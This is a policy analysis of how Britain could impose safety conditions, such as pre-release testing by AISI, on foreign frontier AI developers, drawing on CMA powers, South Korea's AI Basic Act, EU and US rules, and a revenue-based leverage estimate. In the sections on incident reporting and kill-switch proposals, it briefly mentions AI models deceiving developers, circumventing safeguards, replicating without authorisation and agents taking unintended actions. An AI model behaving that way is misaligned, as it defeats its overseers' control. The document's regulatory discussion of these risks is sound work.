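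A duty to publish safety information would probably be lawful. Section 20 lets the CMA require a company to give users clear and accurate information about the designated activity, and a bank choosing a chatbot has good reason to want to know how often it leaks data. The CMA came close to imposing such a duty when it required Google to credit its sources, partly so that users could check whether an AI answer is true.

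Section 20 also lets the CMA require reasonable notice before a change that is likely to have a material impact on users. Replacing the model behind a chatbot is such a change, so the CMA could arguably require a few weeks' notice. Outside testers might use that time, but the developer would owe the notice to its users, and nothing in the Act would oblige it to give AISI the model.

The legal argument is weak for compulsory testing by AISI, because all three objectives concern users and potential users. If somebody uses a chatbot to help hack a hospital, the patients are harmed whether or not they use the chatbot themselves. The CMA could reply that almost everyone is a potential user, but the Act protects people in their dealings with the service. A court would probably not extend that protection to every harm that another customer might cause.

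Ministers can add to the permitted types in section 20 by regulations that both Houses approve, so they could add "submitting models to independent testing". They cannot change the objectives in section 19 that way, so the CMA would still have to argue that testing was a proportionate way to inform users or treat them fairly. That argument is reasonable for testing a developer's claims about a product on sale in Britain. It is weak for examining a model 30 days before its release anywhere in the world, and it fails for a model that the developer uses only internally.

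Even if the CMA won that argument, another provision would make a safety requirement harder to enforce. A company accused of breaching a conduct requirement has a defence if its conduct brought users benefits that outweigh any harm to competition, provided that the conduct was proportionate and necessary for those benefits. Parliament wrote this defence for competition disputes, and skipping a safety test may not harm competition at all. A developer could therefore argue that its users gained from having the model a month earlier and that there was no harm to competition to weigh against this.

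The power is therefore useful for informing users about a product's risks but poorly suited to controlling those risks. A government that wanted to control them would do better to add safety to the objectives through an Act of Parliament, or to pass a separate statute.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest existing example of a mid-sized country binding foreign frontier developers by statute. It came into force on 22 January 2026, and Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that this made South Korea the first country with formal safety requirements for frontier AI. The Act applies to systems outside South Korea if they affect users or the market there.

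The Act regulates three kinds of AI. Companies offering generative AI must tell users that they are using it. Providers of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care and hiring, must keep records, have humans supervise the system and be able to explain its decisions. Article 32 covers "high-performance" AI, the category meant for frontier models.

A high-performance model is one whose training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single sums on numbers with a decimal point. If a developer had 100,000 chips, each doing a useful 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would reach the threshold in:

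10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advises American exporters that the criteria include the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, as well as computing power.

A company knows how much computing power it has used before it releases a model, and the threshold does not affect small firms. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a model can be among the best in the world and still fall below the threshold. The ministry also cannot see inside a data centre in Texas, so it depends largely on the developer to report whether a model is above the threshold.

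Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that sets out the details, including reporting deadlines. The Act does not require outside testing, and developers do not need government approval before releasing a model.

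American developers probably do much of this already. California's law on frontier models, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same figure of 10²⁶ and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The Korean duty may matter more for a Chinese developer, or if California weakens its law.

### The representative in Seoul

A ministry needs someone to write to. Article 36 obliges a foreign AI company without a Korean address or office to appoint a local representative, if it meets any one of three thresholds:

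- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million users a day in South Korea

The representative submits the safety reports, and the Act treats the representative's breaches as the company's own. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the thresholds shield all but the largest technology companies. That is fair for the total revenue and user thresholds, but any frontier developer would pass the $6.6 million threshold for AI revenue.

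The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which the hypothetical developer with £1.4 billion of yearly UK revenue would earn in about six minutes. A company can be fined for failing to appoint a representative. For breaches of the high-impact rules, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a company can be fined only if it has ignored an order to correct them.

Even these fines are on hold until at least 2027. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year in September 2025. Industry wanted more than a grace period, and CCIA (2025), a submission from an American technology trade association, raised serious concerns about the transparency duties, the definition of high-impact AI and the impact assessments. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*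 (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves but promised flexible enforcement.

*국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea on 7 August, reported that Anthropic was the only foreign company to have both appointed a representative and registered it. Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork. OpenAI had not finished registering, more than six months after the law took effect. The ministry planned to meet the foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delays and urge them to register.

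The companies may have innocent reasons. People in the industry told the site that the companies were already talking to the ministry and did not see the form as urgent. Some may also have been waiting for a bill, introduced in May, that would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to name it as their representative. The law is also unclear about whether OpenAI, which has a Korean subsidiary, needs a representative. Article 36 covers companies without an address or office in the country, but a ministry official said the requirement depends on who runs the service, so a company whose foreign headquarters runs it may still need one.

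South Korea's privacy law also has a representative rule. The regulator found that 16 foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or some other company as their representative instead. A law firm that can accept letters still cannot explain why a model behaved as it did.

South Korea's consumer regulator is taking a stricter approach to a similar duty. It has told large foreign platforms, including OpenAI and Google, to appoint representatives under the e-commerce law by 21 January 2027. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reported that companies that fail to comply may face immediate investigation, although there is a three-month grace period.

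The AI Basic Act is binding, but the enforcement visible so far concerns registration. No developer is known to have changed a model, delayed a release or left the country because of the Act. Lawyers still find it hard to say who owes which duty. A speaker at a Seoul event in November also thought the law lacked an adequate procedure for deciding who is liable when an AI system acts by itself and causes harm (reported in 김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

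### Speed, certainty and fit

| Case | Law used | Time taken | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection | 29 days from order to return | Age button in Italy, opt-out across Europe, some information beyond |
| DeepSeek's warnings, Italy | Consumer protection | About six months | Italian-language warnings |
| Grok's images, several countries | Online safety and content rules | Days | Partly worldwide, partly by country |
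| Chatbots in WhatsApp, Italy and Brazil | Competition | Weeks | By national telephone number |
| Google's AI search, UK | Digital markets | Nearly two years | Mainly answers shown to UK users |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | AI statute | In force a year after promulgation, with no fines before 2027 | No known change to a model |

The authorities that got quick results could act before proving a breach. Italy's regulators and CADE could issue temporary orders, and Indonesia and Malaysia could block a service outright. Those powers are also the riskiest for the regulator, which acts on incomplete evidence and may later lose in court. The CMA instead consulted at each stage and gave reasons for every clause. Its requirements should be harder to overturn, but Google changed its search pages again while the CMA was still finishing the rules.

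Speed also depended on what the authority wanted. OpenAI could write a privacy notice in a month, and Meta could exempt telephone numbers starting with +39 in less. A developer could not retrain a frontier model that fast, and no authority in these cases asked for it. Several authorities got companies to change the text around a chatbot or who could use it. The change to Grok's image editing came closest to changing what a model would do, but a company can make that sort of change with filters, without altering the model.

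Only the Korean Act addresses the dangers of a powerful model itself, but the Korean ministry has little means of pressing a company that files its reports late. Data protection law can stop a service that mishandles personal data, but it does not obviously apply to a model that is good at finding security holes. British ministers drafting a bill could combine Korean-style duties on developers with an Italian-style power to suspend a service while the regulator investigates. They would have to decide how much evidence the regulator needs before suspending a service. Italy acted on a fault that users had already noticed, whereas testing a model before release is meant to allow action before anyone is harmed.

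## Which safety conditions a single country can secure

On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which reads like a list of conditions for a future AI bill. The MPs found that the UK lacked, or had too little of, ten things:

1. definitions of harm and of acceptable risk
2. statutory powers for access to models
3. independent checks on companies' safety claims
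4. controls on training, containment and the use of models inside the company before release
5. evidence of safety before release
6. compulsory incident reporting
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. liability and redress
10. protection for whistleblowers

The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will show AISI a new model before release, disclose an incident, or act when AISI disagrees with it about a model. They made recommendations on all ten gaps and asked ministers for one strategy for how existing and new laws would fit together. They thought the UK might need five approaches at once: rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for users, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

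British law can apply to a foreign company that sells in Britain, so the MPs' description of most of the leading developers as outside the UK's "jurisdictional reach" is too pessimistic if taken literally. But some of the ten demands would require a company to change what it does in California, while others would require no changes abroad.

### Local and global conditions

A developer can meet a local condition by changing only what people in one country receive. DeepSeek's warning in Italian and Meta's exemption for telephone numbers beginning with +39 were both local. A global condition requires the developer to change how it builds, keeps or releases a model for everybody. A limit on the size of training runs is global because British and American customers use the same trained model.

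The location of the work does not determine which users a safety measure affects. A filter that engineers in San Francisco wrote for British accounts would affect only those accounts, while the results of an AISI test in London would apply to everyone who uses the tested model.

The order of release also affects how well a condition works. Suppose a developer launches a model in the United States a month before releasing it in Britain. A British age check would be just as effective, since it would start when British children could first sign up. But a British test for hacking ability would be much less effective, because the criminals who attack British hospitals often live elsewhere and would already have had the model for a month.

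### Changing what British users get

Safeguards and user protections are the easiest conditions to secure. The developer would have to block certain answers, check ages, label AI output or handle complaints for accounts in Britain. An official can check most of this by opening a British account. If the harm falls on the user, such as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to stop eating, the protection works just as well even if the product has been available in America for months. Some people will avoid these measures by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their device appear to be in another country. VPN apps rose to the top of the British download charts when age checks for pornography began in July 2025.

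The same filter does little to protect third parties. If a model refused to tell British accounts how to break into a hospital's network, a criminal abroad could still ask it.

A single country can also set liability rules within its borders. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their models. Those organisations are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm. Parliament could stop developers from enforcing contract terms that shift liability to a British hospital or council. Developers could keep those terms for customers elsewhere, but large enough losses in Britain would give them a reason to build safer models.

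A British power to halt deployment would also have a mostly local effect. The developer could comply by refusing British accounts, and officials would see at once whether it had. The order would protect British users from a faulty product, but the model would remain available to everyone else.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes some MPs' proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let ministers shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system threatened a large-scale emergency. Ministers could use this power against a copy of an open model on a British server, which an order to a developer in Hangzhou would not affect, but not against an agent running in Virginia.

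Several American proposals would let the US government stop a release at its source. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft would allow the government to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft with a similar power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts an earlier Anthropic plan, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed tests, with OpenAI's plan for an evaluator without that power. If Parliament copied the power in Anthropic's draft, a British minister could use it only to keep the model out of Britain.

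### Tests, evidence and incident reports

Other conditions require a developer to give a government information, such as test results. A test result that is true in Britain is also true elsewhere, but the developer can provide it late.

For pre-release testing, the developer should preferably hand over the model with its safeguards switched off, so that testers can see everything it can do. AISI would know whether it had received a model, but it would find it harder to tell whether customers later got the same one, so it would have to repeat some tests on the public version. If the model is already on sale abroad, AISI can still use the tests to tell banks and hospitals what to fix, but it can no longer warn them before attackers have the model.

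Publishing safety evidence means writing down which tests the company ran, what they showed, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to assess risks throughout a system's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and establish what to do if a model crossed one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with industry and academics, called the pledges a good starting point for law but warned that not all of them would translate easily into legal duties. One reason is that a company that sets its own threshold can comply by setting a lax one.

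Anyone can see whether a company has published its evidence, but checking whether the evidence is true requires access to the model, which is why the MPs listed independent verification as a separate gap. The evidence is about as useful whichever country gets the product first, as long as the law requires companies to publish it when the product first launches anywhere, rather than when it launches in Britain.

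What developers must report depends on how the law defines an incident. In September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked four developers whether they would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control might be failing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). All of these can happen without anyone being hurt. California's present law is narrower, and counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would count both even if no one is harmed, along with cases where a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*. A separate House bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous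 activity after discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

A British definition of a reportable incident would need to include events that begin in a foreign laboratory. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to MPs in September, described several cases over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported them. No British law required either company to disclose these cases, and a duty limited to harm in the UK might not have covered them.

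A ministry cannot easily discover an incident a company has hidden. It would rely largely on employees willing to speak, so incident reporting and whistleblower protection would need to be in the same bill. Selling elsewhere first would not exempt a developer from the reporting duty, as long as the duty covers incidents before release.

### Weights, laboratories and training

To obey a limit on releasing weights, a developer would have to withhold them everywhere. If it blocked only British addresses, other sites would host copies within hours. Officials would notice a breach immediately but could not undo it. Some of the Chinese developers that publish weights also have little British revenue to lose.

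Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, proposed that a British law should cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. This would settle whether the law applied to a company in Hangzhou, but it would not give Britain anything to withhold from that company. They also suggested offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certification. This looks more promising, because a developer trying to win cautious business customers might want the certificate. Ministers could also forbid cloud companies from offering a particular open model in Britain. That would keep the model out of many insurers' software, but criminals could still run it on their own computers.

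Controls on internal use cover what a developer does with a model before anyone outside the company has access to it. One such use is having AI improve AI "without humans in the loop", the risk that Byrne raised with Burnham. A condition might require the developer to assess a model before its own staff rely on it, monitor agents that can change its systems, and have a person approve changes to the next model. Launch dates are irrelevant to these controls because the risk comes before any sale.

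Britain would struggle to check whether a company in San Francisco was meeting its conditions, because British inspectors cannot enter the company's office without permission and would know mostly what it chose to tell them. Parliament could, however, let them enter Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, so Britain could regulate part of one frontier developer's research as it would any other laboratory in the country. Alphabet might respond by moving the sensitive work to California, which would worry a government that wants AI jobs.

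Controls on training burden developers most, because a developer would have to limit or abandon a model it had planned to build. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and that developing one in Britain would endanger the country's security. He also seeks a worldwide ban, which would be necessary because models built abroad would still reach Britain. British officials could detect a very large training run in Britain from its electricity demand and chip purchases, but they could not monitor for one in Texas.

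### What developers already have to do

A British rule burdens a developer only where it goes beyond the rules the developer already follows. Three of those existing rules matter most.

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Makers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out one accepted way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must show in another way that they comply.

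The other two are SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act. New York's governor had the RAISE Act amended to resemble SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Makers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | Much the same as California |
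| Safety evidence | Safety framework and model report, sent to the Commission's AI Office | Published framework, and a report with each new model | Published framework |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside testing | Expected under the code, with exceptions | Not required, but the company must disclose any | Not required |
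| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

The hypothetical developer with £40 billion of yearly revenue would face a fine of up to 3%, or £1.2 billion, under the EU's rules, which gives it a far stronger reason to comply with them than with the American ones.

A British duty to send AISI the framework, model report and incident reports that developers prepare for the EU would add very little work if it used the European threshold and deadlines and accepted the documents unchanged. California also makes large developers send its emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Parliament could ask for copies, which would give AISI some information about risks inside the laboratories without a British inspection.

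A copied rule would change little at first, but it would protect Britain if the originals disappeared. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws, and Brussels could weaken its code. In 2024 Caputo and colleagues hoped for a "London Effect", in which British rules would influence companies abroad, because they thought relatively few such rules existed yet. Now that more do, Britain will probably get more by matching other jurisdictions' paperwork requirements and saving its influence for something they do not require.

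Pre-release access for a government tester is the obvious condition for a country to seek. Under the European code, independent evaluators should examine the riskiest models, but a company can avoid this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched and found no suitable evaluator. The Commission can demand access to a model for its own evaluation, but the Act does not make this a routine step before release. Neither American state requires outside testing.

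### Writing one condition

A first attempt at such a rule might read:

> A developer must give AISI access to each new frontier model at least 30 days before releasing it in the UK.

The hypothetical developer could comply by giving AISI the model on 1 March, launching in New York the same day, and launching in London on 31 March. The rule therefore has to refer to the first release in any country.

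The company might still launch early in New York. If the penalty is that it cannot sell that one model in Britain, it can skip Britain for a version while its British customers keep using the old one. The duty should instead cover all new models from every company that supplies any frontier model in Britain. Launching early in New York would then break British law, even if the company never offered the new model in London.

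The rule should also define "access". Otherwise, a developer might supply a slow connection to a model that refuses every dangerous question, and AISI would learn only that the refusals work. The rule should require a version of the model without safeguards, enough computing capacity to run the tests, and engineers who will answer questions. The 30 days should start only when AISI has all of these. AISI should have three working days to say what is missing, so that it can't delay a launch by repeatedly asking for more.

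The rule also has to define "release". Developers often let selected customers use a model first and call this a preview. If a preview doesn't count, a developer could give the model to 500 companies while AISI waited. The rule should count use by anyone outside the corporate group as release, except for a small number of testers who have agreed to keep the model confidential. It also has to cover supply through cloud companies, or a developer could close its British app and sell the same model through Amazon.

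"New frontier model" is the hardest phrase to define. The committee asked in September whether companies should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent tests, and a rule based only on the developer's judgment would let them. A computing threshold is easier to check, but a developer can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and give it much of the same ability with far fewer operations. The rule should count the operations used for the larger model as well. It should also treat an update as a new model if the update does markedly better on dangerous tasks, listed in advance by AISI, than the version AISI tested.

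With those changes, the condition reads:

The duty applies to any corporate group that supplies a frontier model in the UK, directly or through another company. A model counts as a frontier model if its training, including the training of any model whose answers it learned from, used more computing power than the limit set in regulations. The group must give AISI full access to each new frontier model for at least 30 days before anyone outside the group, apart from a limited number of confidential testers, can use it in any country. Full access means the model with and without its safeguards, the capacity to test it, its documentation, and help from engineers who know it. The 30 days start when AISI has all of this, and AISI must name anything missing within three working days. The secretary of state may shorten the 30 days where delay would be dangerous. An updated model counts as new if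 it performs markedly better on AISI's listed tasks than the version AISI last tested. The group must tell AISI when it starts using a new frontier model for its own research, and must confirm at release that the public model is the one AISI tested. If AISI reports a serious risk to people in the UK, the secretary of state may suspend supply of the model in the UK.

Clauses 2 and 7 deliberately differ in reach. The worldwide part is a short, predictable wait that a developer can build into its timetable. The open-ended power covers only Britain, because Washington would resist much more strongly if a British minister could delay an American launch indefinitely. That power belongs to the secretary of state rather than AISI, which the Tony Blair Institute argued would lose its trusted position if it became a regulator.

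Clause 6 requires only notice of internal use. Requiring 30 days of testing before a company's own engineers could use a model would better address the concerns in AISI's letter, but it would regulate daily work in a California office that nobody in Britain could inspect.

The Institute also advised leaving thresholds and the details of model access to regulators and expert bodies, so the Act itself could contain the duty while regulations set the 30 days and the computing figure. The number of days affects AISI's workload too. If ten groups each released six new models a year, AISI would have about five in testing at any time:

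60 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 5

That seems manageable for a technical staff of more than a hundred, but not if small updates keep counting as new models. Caputo and colleagues propose that British officials rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, which could reduce the workload. For example, AISI could accept some American test results if it could see how the testers obtained them.

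The text has no exception for cases where a foreign government asks a developer to hold a model back, as the White House did in September. The White House has since dropped its request but could make another. With an exception, a developer that disliked the duty could try to avoid it by lobbying its own government to make such a request.

A company with no British business could still publish its weights without showing them to AISI first. Any other company could avoid this requirement only by ending all supply of frontier models in Britain, including through cloud companies. For the hypothetical developer, that would mean giving up £1.4 billion in annual revenue to avoid a 30-day wait.

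## Estimating a country's leverage

Leverage is what a developer would lose by refusing a condition, compared with what accepting it would cost. A developer deciding whether to give up £1.4 billion of revenue to avoid a 30-day wait would compare the profit it stood to lose with everything the wait would cost it, including in other countries. An official can estimate both with a short calculation.

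### The calculation

A developer that cares only about money will accept a condition if:

lost UK profit + other losses from refusing > cost of complying at home + cost that spills over abroad

Lost UK profit is the developer's revenue from British customers minus the costs it would avoid by not serving them. Refusing here means leaving the UK entirely, since that is the only way to avoid the duty drafted in the previous section. The other losses are those that don't appear in sales figures, such as the loss of researchers who would resign if the company closed its London office.

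The cost at home includes the test itself and any British sales the developer loses while it waits. The cost abroad includes sales lost in other countries if those countries have to wait too, and the chance that other governments will copy the condition.

The hypothetical developer has £1.4 billion of UK revenue. At a 30% profit margin, it would lose £420 million in profit a year by leaving. Suppose it launches one important model a year, a test costs £20 million, and delaying a launch costs 1% of a year's revenue in the markets that wait. This estimate leaves out the precedent and the other losses for now.

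If only the UK launch waits: £20m + (1% × £1.4bn) = £34m

If the whole world waits: £20m + (1% × £40bn) = £420m

The developer would easily accept the first condition, because leaving would cost it twelve times as much as complying. With the second condition, leaving and complying would cost the same. The developer still has only £420 million to lose in Britain, but £386 million of the cost of complying now falls abroad.

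Britain provides 3.5% of the developer's worldwide revenue. At a 30% margin, those sales earn the developer 1.05% of its worldwide revenue. As a rule of thumb, then, a country acting alone with that share of sales can impose yearly costs of up to about 1% of worldwide revenue on a developer with that margin.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were. All figures are in millions of pounds a year.

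| Assumption | Lost by refusing | Cost if only the UK waits | Cost if the world waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 420 | 34 | 420 |
| UK is 2% of revenue | 240 | 28 | 420 |
| UK is 5% of revenue | 600 | 40 | 420 |
| Margin is 15% | 210 | 34 | 420 |
| Margin is 60% | 840 | 34 | 420 |
| Delay costs 0.3% of revenue | 420 | 24 | 140 |
| Delay costs 6% of revenue | 420 | 104 | 2,420 |
| One-in-four chance that a similar country adds its own wait | 420 | 43 | 525 |
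| Six launches a year | 420 | 204 | 2,520 |

The developer accepts a wait that applies only in Britain in every row. Whether it accepts a worldwide wait depends on almost every assumption, but most on how much a delay costs and how often it happens.

The last row shows a problem with the duty drafted earlier, which applies to each new frontier model. With six launches a year, the developer could afford £70 million for each one. After paying for the test, it could lose at most £50 million of sales per launch, about 1.5% of its normal worldwide sales over 30 days.

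A wait could cost a developer that little for two reasons. First, AISI could work while the developer runs its own pre-launch safety tests. Second, the duty would apply to every company that supplies frontier models in Britain, so the developer's main rivals would also have to wait to launch their new models. Customers who wanted a newer model in the meantime could get one only from a company with no British business. A duty on one developer alone would cost that developer much more.

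### What the company figures add

Anthropic is the easiest frontier developer to compare with the example because it is preparing to list its shares. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra estimates that the company's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the listing documents, puts the share of 2025 revenue from outside the United States at about a third. That is one figure for all foreign countries, so Britain's part has to be a guess. Anthropic does not sell in China, and Britain makes up about 6% of the world economy outside the United States and China. If British customers spent in proportion, they would provide:

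1/3 × 6% = 2% of revenue

If they spent twice as much as their share of the economy suggests, the figure would be 4%. At Anthropic's October rate, 2% to 4% is between $1.6 billion and $3.2 billion a year. The example's £1.4 billion (about $1.9 billion) is within that range, but its 3.5% share is towards the upper end of the 2% to 4% range.

Foreign markets look larger by user numbers than by revenue. In September 2025 nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, Malay Mail (2025) reported, and people in South Korea, Australia and Singapore used it more per head than Americans did. Yet foreign consumers and businesses together brought in only a third of Anthropic's revenue that year. OpenAI has the largest consumer audience, with more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users in August 2026, according to Sacra. Even if British people used ChatGPT at twice the world's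 average rate, they would make up about 17 million of those users.

Business customers matter more to revenue. Customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in 2026, an average of 5% each, so losing one of them could reduce revenue more than losing the British market. About 47% of 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. Revenue from a British bank that uses Claude through Amazon may not be counted as British, depending on whether Anthropic records the bank's location or Amazon's.

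### Margins, delays and motives

The example's 30% margin looks high compared with Anthropic's. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic made an operating loss on $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter. Before share-based pay and some charitable contributions, its operating margin was 15%.

But an operating margin understates the profit Anthropic would lose by leaving Britain, because it subtracts the cost of training models, which Anthropic would go on doing. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in that quarter, including training, and subtracting all of it still leaves 42% of revenue. A developer leaving Britain would save only the computing costs of serving British customers, along with some sales costs and payments to resellers. The profit it gave up could easily be more than 30% of its British revenue.

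A country has less leverage during a shortage of computing power than during a glut, even if its customers spend the same amount. Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term capacity to keep up with demand. A company in that position could stop serving Britain and use the same chips for customers elsewhere, so it might lose very little. If it withdrew when it had idle chips, it would still owe the rent on them and would lose most of the revenue from Britain.

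Anthropic's growth also gives a rough idea of what a delay might cost. Between July and October, its annualized revenue rose by about $5 billion a month. If a 30-day wait stopped all growth for a month and sales then caught up at once, the company would lose about $0.2 billion, or 0.3% of a year's revenue. If sales instead stayed a month behind for the whole following year, it would lose $5 billion, or 6%. The upper figure is certainly too high, because much of the growth comes from new customers for existing models. Still, the true cost could be above or below the 1% in the example.

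Customers respond to which company has the best model. Sacra describes businesses that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each release. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. He also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improving AI. If the company believes that, it would resist limits on using AI in its own research much more strongly than it would resist pre-release testing. Mowshowitz understands that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

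The calculation also assumes that a company wants only profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. After the listing, its founders are due to hold just over half the votes on most matters. They could accept a condition that loses the company money, or refuse a profitable one on principle. An official should use the calculation to see whether the company has a financial reason to refuse, and then ask what its leaders want.

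### What sales leave out

London has many AI researchers, and a company that closed its laboratory there would lose some of them to rivals. If a hundred people quit rather than move, and replacing each one cost £1 million, the developer would lose £100 million. In the break-even case, that loss would make accepting the condition clearly the better choice. But a company can stop selling in Britain and keep its laboratory open, so the researchers add little leverage unless the condition also applies to the laboratory.

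Britain has more leverage over Google than over a developer that sells only AI models. Google could withdraw its Gemini models from Britain, but it would still have its search engine, YouTube, Android and Google DeepMind there. Those businesses give ministers more to bargain with and courts more to fine.

The leverage from data centres is harder to estimate. In September 2025 Microsoft announced £22 billion of British infrastructure and Google £5 billion of research and infrastructure, part of pledges the government valued at £150 billion. Sackley (2025), in *Britain Doesn’t Need a $1 Trillion Company; It Needs a Trillion-dollar System*, judged that only about £40 billion of the total was real and near-term. A finished data centre gives the country some leverage because the owner cannot move the building. Before construction, the company has the advantage because it can threaten to build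 elsewhere.

The threat is credible in Britain's case. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that some projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America. In addition, most of the pledges come from cloud companies and property investors, and a frontier developer that rents their computers has less tied up in Britain than they do.

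The government is also a customer, but it has put little of that relationship into binding terms. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Cambridge policy brief, points out that the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere are non-binding. Ministers could refuse to buy from a developer that would not allow tests, perhaps without a new law. They would then have to find another supplier for any hospital or department that already relied on the product.

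AISI adds to Britain's leverage by making British conditions less expensive for developers to accept. If AISI's testers find a security hole before release, the developer can fix it before criminals find it, and a favourable report may reassure cautious customers. Cavanaugh and Singer say AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and that the British industry that checks AI systems employs more than 12,500 people. If a £20 million test saved the developer £15 million of its own work, the net cost would be £5 million. But American government testers could provide much the same benefit, so a developer that left Britain would not lose all of it.

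### What Britain would lose

A threat to exclude a company from the market works only if the government is willing to do without the company's product. British customers pay the hypothetical developer £1.4 billion a year, so its models must be worth at least that much to them. If it left and they moved to rivals' models that were worth a tenth less to them, they would lose about £140 million a year, a third of what the developer would lose, plus the trouble of switching.

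If every leading developer left, the loss would be far greater. Businesses would lose tools that their foreign competitors still had. Security teams would lose a way to find vulnerabilities in British systems, while attackers abroad could keep using the same models. Open models would reduce the loss, and American hosting companies already offer Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese one. But in AISI's tests, open models were several months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and a ministry might not want to depend on them.

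However, developers would struggle to leave together. If revenue is split in the same way as users, the hypothetical developer has 40% of a British market worth £3.5 billion. If its rivals left, it could stay, comply, and make up to £1.05 billion of profit a year at the same margin. An agreement to leave as a group would risk a competition case. The incentive to stay and take rivals' customers gives Britain some leverage that any one company's profits do not reflect.

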